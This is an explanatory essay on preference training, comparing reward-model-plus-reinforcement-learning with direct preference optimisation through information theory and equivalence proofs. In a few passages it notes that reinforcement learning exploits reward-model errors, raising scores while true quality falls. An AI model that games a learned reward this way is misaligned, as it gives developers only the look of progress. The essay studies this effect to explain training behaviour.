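# Why training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning can beat fitting a language model directly to preference data

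## Two ways to train on preference data, and the puzzle they pose

Developers usually finish a chat assistant by training it on human preferences. Labellers read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers like the marked ones. Developers can do this in two ways. Direct training fits the language model itself to the labelled pairs. Two-stage training first fits a second network, the reward model, to the pairs, so that it gives high scores to answers people would prefer. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

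Two-stage training often produces a better model than direct training, and it is hard to see why. A reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the labelled pairs and the network it started from, and direct training can use both. Reinforcement learning adds no new human labels. Yet *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons by university groups, companies and open-source developers in which two-stage training did better. However, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known direct method, reported that it did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

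### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that a labeller preferred and the answer $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) released 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, and much of the research on the puzzle uses pairs from this dataset. The labels are noisy. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A model of such data therefore has to predict the probability of a choice rather than the choice itself.

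The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. The assumption is made for convenience. Swamy and colleagues call it unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters but, like nearly everyone, adopt it for most of their analysis.

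To build a reward model, developers generally take a language model and add a small linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The output is one number for the whole answer, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

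where $D$ is the set of preference pairs. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with a large neural network supplying the score. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by a margin of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin adds 1.31. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labels, that is, choosing the reward model under which the labellers' actual choices were most probable. Most developers go through the data only once, Lambert notes, because further passes tend to overfit.

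### Two-stage training, step by step

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a pretrained language model to imitate good written answers. The result is the starting policy, where "policy" means the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The developer keeps a frozen copy as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the recipe of Stiennon and colleagues, another copy, with the scoring layer attached, becomes the reward model.

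Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates an answer to a prompt, and the reward model assigns the finished answer a single score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The loop repeats with new answers from the updated policy. Ordinary gradient descent isn't enough on its own because gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of each word.

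The loop maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The expected reward is an average over answers that the current policy writes, which need not resemble any answer in the preference data. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With its arguments in this order, it is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, again over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the trained policy often writes answers to which the reference policy gave little probability. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. In practice, developers subtract the penalty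 from each answer's score before the update.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Staying close matters because the reward model is only an estimate, and reinforcement learning will exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that too much optimisation against a learned reward eventually lowers true quality while the score keeps rising.

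### Direct preference optimisation

The objective above has an exact solution, at least on paper. For a given reward $r$, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the soft-optimal policy. It multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference policy writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the soft-optimal policy writes B 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, which penalizes departures from the reference policy less, it writes B 86% of the time.

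Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss yields the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

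$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the same logistic regression as before, except that the implicit reward, $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, replaces the reward model's score. The implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, and it is high for an answer that training has made more probable than it was under the reference policy. In the example with $\beta = 1$, A's probability fell from 90% to 77% and B's rose from 10% to 23%. Those probabilities are enough to work out that B's reward exceeds A's by 1. The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this correspondence.

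DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, so its loss includes only answers already in the data set. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly. Lambert stresses that DPO and related methods tackle the same preference problem as reinforcement learning, using the same data and much less computing.

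The algebra leaves one difference in form between the two kinds of reward model. A language model assigns probability token by token, so the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is the implicit reward. A separate reward model assigns a single score to the complete answer. Swamy and colleagues call the first kind "local" and the second "global".

### Online DPO, best-of-N and win rate

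DPO and PPO differ in their loss, their optimiser, the source of their answers and whether they use a reward model. For a cleaner test, researchers use online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to answers that the policy itself has produced. Swamy and colleagues drew 25 answers from a starting policy for each prompt in the preference data, ranked them with a separate reward model, and treated the top answer as preferred and the bottom one as rejected. They then ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings they had used for the human pairs, so that only the training pairs differed. The 2026 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that neither method uses the reward model's raw scores in this set-up, only which answer won.

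"Reinforcement learning" has thus become a loose term in this debate. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also used a loss related to DPO's, instead of PPO, on both sides of its comparison. Such experiments test the value of combining a reward model with fresh samples, not the value of PPO.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without any further training of the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This makes it convenient for comparing reward models, because each can choose from the same candidates. Best-of-N still moves the distribution of answers away from the original policy, by a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ according to the formula in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), or about 2.3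 for N = 25.

Most results in this literature are win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed comparison answer, so 50% means the two are at parity. The judge and the comparison answers vary between papers. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare the model's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Swamy and colleagues also used human-written summaries for comparison, but their judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues used a trained preference model as the judge and a fixed policy's answers for comparison. Win rates from these three papers therefore can't be compared with one another.

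Judges' preferences about length also make such results harder to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues reported that people preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter two-stage model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. Because the study compares two-stage training with imitation, it shows that preference data are useful but leaves open whether a separate reward model is the best way to use them.

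### Three situations under one word

Training is "online" when the policy generates new answers during training and something evaluates them. The term covers three situations, which differ in where the evaluation comes from.

The reward model that labels the new answers is fitted to a fixed set of preference pairs, so everything it can contribute about human taste comes from those pairs and its starting checkpoint. Tang and colleagues raise the objection that the advantage of online methods is already well known in reinforcement learning, and reply that the older results assume access to the true reward. That assumption fits a robot that tries a new movement and finds out whether it falls over, but a policy that tries a new answer gets only the reward model's prediction.

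(b) People, or a stronger model acting as judge, label the new answers. Stiennon and colleagues partly did this, sending summaries from the current policy to labellers and retraining on the growing collection. (They called this "offline" because the labels arrived in large batches, so a method called "offline" may still collect new labels.) In online AI feedback, a language model picks the better of two answers sampled from the current policy in each round. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classes this method as online DPO. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes a variant in which the judge supplies a reward instead of a binary choice. Each new label can add information that the original pairs lacked, so it isn't puzzling if the resulting model is better.

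(c) A program checks the answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used this for mathematics and for instructions with precise, testable requirements. The policy earns a reward only if the program confirms that its answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends program-checked rewards wherever a task allows them, because they take few resources to run and because a policy can't get a high score from a test suite with an answer that only sounds good, as it can from a learned scorer. Most open-ended helpfulness tasks can't be checked this way. Each check also gives the learner new, accurate information about an answer nobody had graded before.

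The puzzle concerns only situation (a), so some evidence that looks relevant does not apply. Swamy and colleagues mention DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 among the successes of reinforcement learning that need explaining, but Lambert classes R1 under training with verifiable rewards, which is situation (c). Even a large gain there would not show whether a reward model is worth training on old preference pairs.

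### The question in its precise form

Swamy and colleagues, in a paper first posted in March 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, ask what advantage a two-stage, online procedure offers if the aim is just to maximise the likelihood of the data. Both losses above correspond to maximum likelihood. Fitting a reward model searches over reward functions, while DPO searches over policies, and each policy doubles as a reward function. Direct training therefore maximises the likelihood of the preference pairs in one step, whereas two-stage training finds the reward function that makes the pairs most likely and then has to turn it into a policy.

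The standard defences of reinforcement learning do not carry over easily to language models. One is that a learner who acts for itself makes its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them, as a driver learns to steer back from the edge of the road. Swamy and colleagues answer that a language model normally cannot delete a token it has written, so it is unclear what recovery would mean. Another defence is that rewards are simpler than the behaviour they call for, and so easier to learn. The classical versions of that argument assume that the learner picks the reward from a small family of simple functions, but developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues also raise a more basic difficulty. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, passing the preference data through a reward model can lose information about human preferences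 but cannot add any.

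## What the data-processing inequality rules out and what it allows

The data-processing inequality rules out one explanation for the success of two-stage training: that the reward model uncovers human preferences that were in neither the data nor the starting checkpoint. The inequality still allows direct training to do worse. Much of the apparent paradox comes from confusing the claim that the reward model adds no new information with the claim that direct training should do at least as well.

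### Mutual information and the inequality

The inequality concerns mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The definition starts from entropy, the average of $\log_2 1/P(X)$, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that comes up heads 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing $Y$ reduces the entropy of $X$:

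$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose one of two answers is better by a reward of 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the better answer 73% of the time. The label reduces the uncertainty about which answer is better from 1 bit to 0.84, so it carries 0.16 bits. Suppose a clerk then copies out the labels and gets one in ten wrong. A copied label is right only 68% of the time and carries 0.10 bits. Someone who has only the copy can't recover the full 0.16 bits, no matter how they process it.

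The general statement is about a chain $X \to Y \to Z$, in which $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. The inequality is $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. The short proof in Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, relies on splitting up the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$, which can be done in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) \;=\; I(X;(Y,Z)) \;=\; I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The term $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is the information $Z$ adds about $X$ once $Y$ is known. It is zero in a Markov chain $X \to Y \to Z$. The term $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ can't be negative, so $I(X;Y)$ is at least as large as $I(X;Z)$.

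The two are equal when $Z$ keeps everything in $Y$ that bears on $X$. For example, the number of heads in a series of tosses reveals as much about a coin's bias as the full sequence does. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Xie writes in the lecture slides *Data-processing, Fano* that processing "may (or may not) lose information".

### From human preferences to the trained policy

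Let $W$ stand for the true preferences, which are unknown, $D$ for the preference pairs and $\hat r$ for the reward model. The simplest picture of two-stage training is the chain

$$W \to D \to \hat r \to \pi$$

The inequality applies to reinforcement learning as well as to reward modeling, so the policy contains no more information about human preferences than the reward model does.

The many new answers that reinforcement learning generates also add variety but no information about $W$, because each answer depends on the current policy and on random numbers that have no connection with what people prefer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality covers random as well as deterministic processing, and that in practice the random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, so the whole procedure is deterministic.

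The simple chain leaves out the starting checkpoint, $C$, which has some information about what people like from pretraining on human writing, before any labelling. We can't add the information that $C$ and $D$ each provide alone to get what they provide together, because variables can be informative jointly and useless apart. Tulsiani gives the example of two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. Neither the second toss nor the third variable alone gives any information about the first toss, but together they determine it. Preference labels are a bit like this, because they are marks attached to strings of text, and a network that can't already process language could do little with them.

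A more accurate chain therefore carries the checkpoint along:

$$W \to (D,C) \to (\hat r, C) \to \pi_{\text{two-stage}}$$

Policy training starts from $C$ and penalises departures from it, so the analysis has to include $C$ through the final stage. The two-stage policy can therefore carry more information about preferences than the reward model does, but no more than $D$ and $C$ together. Direct training draws on the same $D$ and $C$. In the controlled comparison by Swamy and colleagues, the reward model and the directly trained policy start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the checkpoint favours neither route.

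### Why the inequality does not rank the two policies

The chain for direct training is $W \to (D,C) \to \pi_{\text{direct}}$. The inequality sets the same upper limit on the information in both policies, but it doesn't determine which comes closer to that limit. Using it to show that the two-stage policy carries no more information than the direct one would require a chain that runs through the direct policy to the two-stage policy, and neither policy is normally an input to the other. The nearest case is a run in which Swamy and colleagues started online DPO from a policy already trained with DPO. Even there, information from the pairs also reaches the final policy through the reward model, bypassing the DPO policy.

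We would learn little from a ranking by mutual information about which model writes the answers users prefer, because mutual information measures only what an ideal observer could work out about those preferences. Suppose a developer reverses every label before training. The reversed data carry exactly as much information about human preferences as the original data, because reversing the labels again recovers the originals, but a model trained on the reversed data learns to write the answers people rejected.

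Information does limit performance in one respect. By Fano's inequality, anyone who uses data $Y$ to guess which of $M$ possibilities is true will be wrong with probability at least

$$\frac{H(X\mid Y) - 1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 equally likely possibilities, the initial uncertainty is 10 bits. If the data supply 4 of those bits, every method of guessing is wrong at least half the time. A bad method can do far worse. Someone who ignores the data and always guesses the same possibility is wrong 99.9% of the time.

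The best possible method working from the pairs and the checkpoint does at least as well as the best possible method working from the reward model and the checkpoint, since it could begin by fitting the reward model itself. That makes it paradoxical for reinforcement learning on a reward model to beat direct maximum likelihood only if direct maximum likelihood is the best possible method, or close to it, and the inequality does not show that it is. The classical argument for maximum likelihood is that no well-behaved estimator is more accurate when the number of parameters is fixed and the amount of data keeps growing. Preference training is far from those conditions. The 64,832 labels in the Reddit summarisation data can hold at most 64,832 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, and researchers use them to adjust models with billions of parameters.

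Swamy and colleagues don't claim the inequality shows that direct training is better. They end up favouring an explanation based on how many examples a learner needs, which the inequality doesn't cover.

### An estimate that improves when information is thrown away

A small calculation shows how a second step can lose information and still reduce error. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate 100 unknown means, three of which equal 1 and the other 97 equal 0. The statistician has 100 observations of each mean, each with random noise of variance 1.

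The maximum-likelihood estimate of each mean is the average of its 100 observations. These averages are sufficient statistics, so taking them loses no information about the means. Each average has a variance of 0.01, so the expected total squared error over all 100 means is 1.0.

Now the statistician sets to zero every average with an absolute value below 0.30. The three averages near 1 are seven standard deviations above the cutoff, so the statistician almost always keeps them, and they contribute an error of 0.03. An average whose true mean is 0 is kept only 0.27% of the time, and these cases add about 0.03. The total error is about 0.06, roughly 17 times smaller than before.

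The cutoff plainly discards information. Averages of 0.05 and 0.25 both become zero, and nobody who sees only the result can tell them apart. The estimate improves because the cutoff builds in a correct assumption, that most of the means are exactly zero. When that assumption is false the same rule does badly:

| True means | Expected total squared error of the averages | After setting small averages to zero |
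|---|---|---|
| Three equal to 1, 97 equal to 0 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| All 100 equal to 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Two-stage training could beat direct training for a similar reason, if going through a reward model favours policies that happen to suit the problem. The calculation can't establish that it does, and it doesn't show that two steps are necessary. A statistician who knew that most means were zero could build that knowledge into a one-step method, for instance by adding a penalty for non-zero estimates to the likelihood. If a reward model helps by building in a good assumption, it should in principle be possible to build the same assumption into direct training.

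### Whether on-policy samples have value in themselves

On-policy samples are answers sampled from the policy currently in training. An intuitive explanation for the success of online methods is that feedback on these samples gives the learner something qualitatively new. Swamy and colleagues, who attribute this view to Tang and colleagues, argue against it on logical grounds.

Their main point is that the feedback comes from a reward model fitted to the old pairs. Anyone with the pairs, the checkpoint and the random seed could predict every score exactly, so the scores add no information. Writing an answer only adds tokens to the text, so the language model doesn't interact with an outside environment either.

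They also argue that on-policy samples aren't strictly needed to find the best policy for a known reward. In principle one can calculate that policy by soft value iteration, which works backwards from complete answers. Let $v(s)$ be the value of a partial answer $s$, and let $sa$ be the same text with the token $a$ added. For a complete answer, $v$ is simply its reward. For every shorter piece of text,

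$$v(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{\,v(sa)/\beta}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{\,(v(sa)-v(s))/\beta}$$

The first formula computes the value of each partial answer from the values of its possible continuations. The second turns those values into token probabilities. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives exactly that answer's probability under the soft-optimal policy, and the calculation requires no sampling.

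A reward model determines a score for every possible answer, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the product of two enormous numbers, but the scores still have to be computed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers 50 tokens long, there are about $10^{235}$ possible answers to score. Sampling makes the problem manageable by using the available computing on answers the policy is likely to give. The data-processing inequality rules out the claim that on-policy samples carry new information about preferences, but it leaves open the possibility that they save computation.

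### Information that a limited learner can use

Shannon's measure of information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Encrypted messages carry as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the observer. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer is able to use, and define the usable information from $X$ to $Y$ as

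$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

This measures how much the best available prediction of $Y$ improves when the predictor can see $X$ instead of nothing ($\varnothing$). If the family contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Suppose the observer can use only logistic regression on two random bits and wants to predict whether they differ. No weighted sum of the bits helps, so the usable information is zero. If the observer instead receives the precomputed answer, the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to neural networks, whose internal states can hold a lot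 of information about a label in a form that a simple predictor can't use.

The advantage of two-stage training could therefore have a computational explanation. The preference pairs and the checkpoint may contain information about which new answers people would like, but in a form that a run of DPO on the fixed pairs fails to exploit. Fitting a reward model and scoring fresh answers might make that information easier to learn from. The theory allows this but doesn't predict it, because processing can also destroy usable information, as encryption does. Xu and colleagues didn't study preference training.

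Finzi and colleagues go further and separate what a limited observer can learn from what merely looks random to it. They consider all programs that can model some data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

The length of the chosen program, $|P^*|$, is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure that a learner with that time limit can extract. The other term, "time-bounded entropy", is the unpredictability that remains. By this measure, computation can create information. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits. The string's Shannon entropy is only $k$, but its time-bounded entropy is almost $n$ for any observer with realistic computing power. Its epiplexity is close to zero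 because such an observer could learn no pattern from it.

More computation therefore doesn't guarantee that there is more to learn. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three update rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they received more compute, which is the sign of high epiplexity. Yet the three programs are nearly identical and take the same amount of computation to run. By analogy, answers scored by a reward model might teach a policy a great deal or nothing, and only an experiment can show which.

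AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman strength at chess without any human games. It started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short to write down, and training filled its network with megabytes of useful structure. This is good evidence that a model can gain ability from computation alone. But the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas a reward model only estimates what people want. Training against a reward model can make a policy much better at getting high scores without making the scores more accurate.

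*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of financial crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse when measured given the simulator's source code. In preference training, the pairs, the checkpoint and the reward model's training script correspond to that code. Direct training starts with the pairs and the checkpoint but never runs the script, so the scored answers could still be useful to it. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure helps with a particular task.

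### Extra examples that save computation

Extra examples can make a problem easier to solve even when a smaller set already determines the answer. Swamy and colleagues compare this to Sudoku, where filling in more squares makes the puzzle easier even though the original squares already determine the solution. On this view, on-policy samples serve as extra filled squares.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) proved that such cases exist in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*. Their learner sees lists of $n$ numbers, each $-1$, 0 or 1, with at most three of them nonzero. It has to predict a yes-or-no label nearly as well as the best rule that checks whether a weighted sum of the numbers exceeds a threshold. With unlimited computing, a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough. No efficient algorithm can learn from that few, assuming (as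 most computer scientists do) that it is hard to certify that certain random logical formulas have no solution. An efficient algorithm does exist with roughly $n^2$ examples, which for $n = 1{,}000$ is about a thousand times as many, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The result gives only limited support for on-policy samples, because the extra examples in the theorem are fresh draws with genuine labels, while a reward model's labels are guesses derived from the original data. The theorem counts against using such guesses as a substitute. An efficient procedure that generated extra examples from the small sample and then learned from the enlarged set would itself be an efficient learner from the small sample, which the hardness assumption rules out. The proof also covers learners that may output a different kind of rule from the one they are competing with, so changing the representation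 doesn't help.

The gap also depends heavily on the problem. Learning to rank $n$ players from pairwise comparisons is closer to preference learning, and it belongs to an easier version in which each list has only two non-zero numbers. An efficient algorithm for this version needs only slightly more examples than the statistical minimum. But ranking a fixed set of players is much simpler than judging open-ended text.

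A particular algorithm could still benefit from model-labelled answers. DPO may extract less from the pairs than an efficient learner could, and these answers might make up some of the difference. But when Swamy and colleagues tested the idea by nearly tripling the number of such examples, win rates barely moved.

### When new information enters

The logical case against new information holds only as long as everything in the process comes from $D$ and $C$. If people label new answers and produce labels $L$, the total becomes

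$$I\big(W;(D,C,L)\big) = I\big(W;(D,C)\big) + I\big(W; L\mid D,C\big)$$

The last term measures the information the new labels add, which can't exceed the uncertainty about them beforehand. If the existing data predict a label with 99% confidence, collecting it adds at most 0.08 bits. A label that the data can't predict may add up to a full bit, so it makes sense to ask people about answers the reward model is unsure of. A program that checks answers also adds information whenever its result can't be predicted from the pairs and the checkpoint.

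The reward model can also bring in outside information. Swamy and colleagues observe that the best-performing reward models often train on a wider range of data than the preference sets used for direct training. A reward model built on a larger or different checkpoint also starts with information that the policy's checkpoint may lack. In either case, the two-stage policy draws on more information than the directly trained one, so a better result is unsurprising.

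Extra prompts can also provide information about what users ask, even without labels. A developer who compares several training runs by human evaluation and keeps the best one has used those evaluations as preference data, even if no training loss included them. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers have to give both the same labels, checkpoint, prompts and opportunities to choose settings.

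## Proofs that the two routes can end at the same policy

Even with all of that held equal, only two-stage training goes through a reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the two methods nevertheless have exactly the same set of best policies, whichever answers the preference pairs cover. The proofs are short, and whether we can learn much from them about real language models depends on those conditions.

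### Reinforcement learning finds the nearest available policy

The formula for the soft-optimal policy assumes that the developer can choose any distribution over answers, but a real network can produce only some of them. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues begin with a lemma that reinforcement learning picks the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$.

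To see why, write out that divergence for a single prompt and substitute the formula for $\pi_r$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] + \log Z(x)$$

$$= -\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \log Z(x)$$

The large brackets contain the objective that reinforcement learning maximises. The last term, $\log Z(x)$, is the same for every policy, so the policy in $\Pi$ that maximises the objective also minimises the divergence. This policy is the projection of $\pi_r$ onto $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains $\pi_r$, the minimum divergence is zero and reinforcement learning returns $\pi_r$ exactly.

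Swamy and colleagues use the lemma to describe two-stage training as two projections in a row. Fitting the reward model is a projection too, because maximising the likelihood of the labels is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the observed choices to the Bradley-Terry model's predictions. This divergence averages over the pairs in the data, whereas the divergence that reinforcement learning minimises averages over answers the policy writes. Direct training projects the data onto $\Pi$ in one step.

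### The theorem for matching reward functions

For the simplest theorem, Swamy and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and replace the penalty for distance from the reference policy with a reward for entropy. This is equivalent to penalising distance from a policy that gives every answer the same probability. The soft-optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, and the implicit reward in direct training is $\log \pi(y\mid x)$. Let $R(\Pi)$ be the set of these implicit rewards, one for each policy in $\Pi$.

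The theorem assumes that the set of reward models is exactly $R(\Pi)$. Reward modelling and direct training then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they have the same minimisers. Any best-fitting reward function therefore equals $\log \hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$ that is also optimal for direct training. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is proportional to $e^{\log\hat\pi}$, which is $\hat\pi$ itself. Since $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi$, reinforcement learning returns it.

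Sampling and scoring answers therefore only undoes a logarithm. This result is an instance of a familiar property of maximum likelihood, that the best fit doesn't depend on how the model is written down. In the 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also prove a parallel result for demonstrations. A linear form of SPIN, a method that trains a model to favour human-written answers over its own, makes the same average updates as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

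### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Labellers compared A with B four times and chose A three times. They compared B with C three times and chose B twice.

A reward model fits these labels best when its predictions equal the observed frequencies. For A to beat B 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, A's reward must exceed B's by $\log 3$, or 1.10. B's reward must exceed C's by $\log 2$, or 0.69. If C's reward is 0, then B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The exponentials of A's, B's and C's rewards are 6, 2 and 1, so the soft-optimal policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

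Direct training gets there without computing any rewards. With $\log\pi$ as the implicit reward, the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B simplifies to

$$\sigma\big(\log\pi(A) - \log\pi(B)\big) = \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(A)+\pi(B)}$$

The likelihood is highest when this fraction is 3/4 and the corresponding fraction for B and C is 2/3. The only probabilities that satisfy both are again in the ratio 6:2:1.

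Now suppose the reference policy writes A 10% of the time and B and C 45% of the time each. Two-stage training multiplies these probabilities by 6, 2 and 1, which gives 0.60, 0.90 and 0.45, and then divides by their sum to get 0.31, 0.46 and 0.23. DPO looks for the same policy, because its target is the policy whose probabilities, divided by those of the reference policy, are in the ratio 6:2:1.

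| Answer | Fitted reward | Both routes, no reference policy | Reference policy | Both routes, with reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

### Why the reference policy requires another assumption

Without a reference policy, reinforcement learning ends at the policy that best fits the preference pairs, which the network can represent by assumption. Adding a reference policy changes the target to the product of the two policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. A network might be able to represent each policy but not their product.

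The two routes can end at different policies even when the reward functions match as the theorem requires. Suppose a network can represent only the reference policy from the example (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) and the policy that fits the pairs (0.67, 0.22, 0.11), and the reward models can express only the logarithms of these two. The reward model fits the labels perfectly, but the network can't represent the soft-optimal policy (0.31, 0.46, 0.23). Reinforcement learning returns the reference policy unchanged, because its KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy is 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the other policy. DPO selects the other policy, because its total loss on the seven labels is 4.80, compared with 4.85 for the reference policy.

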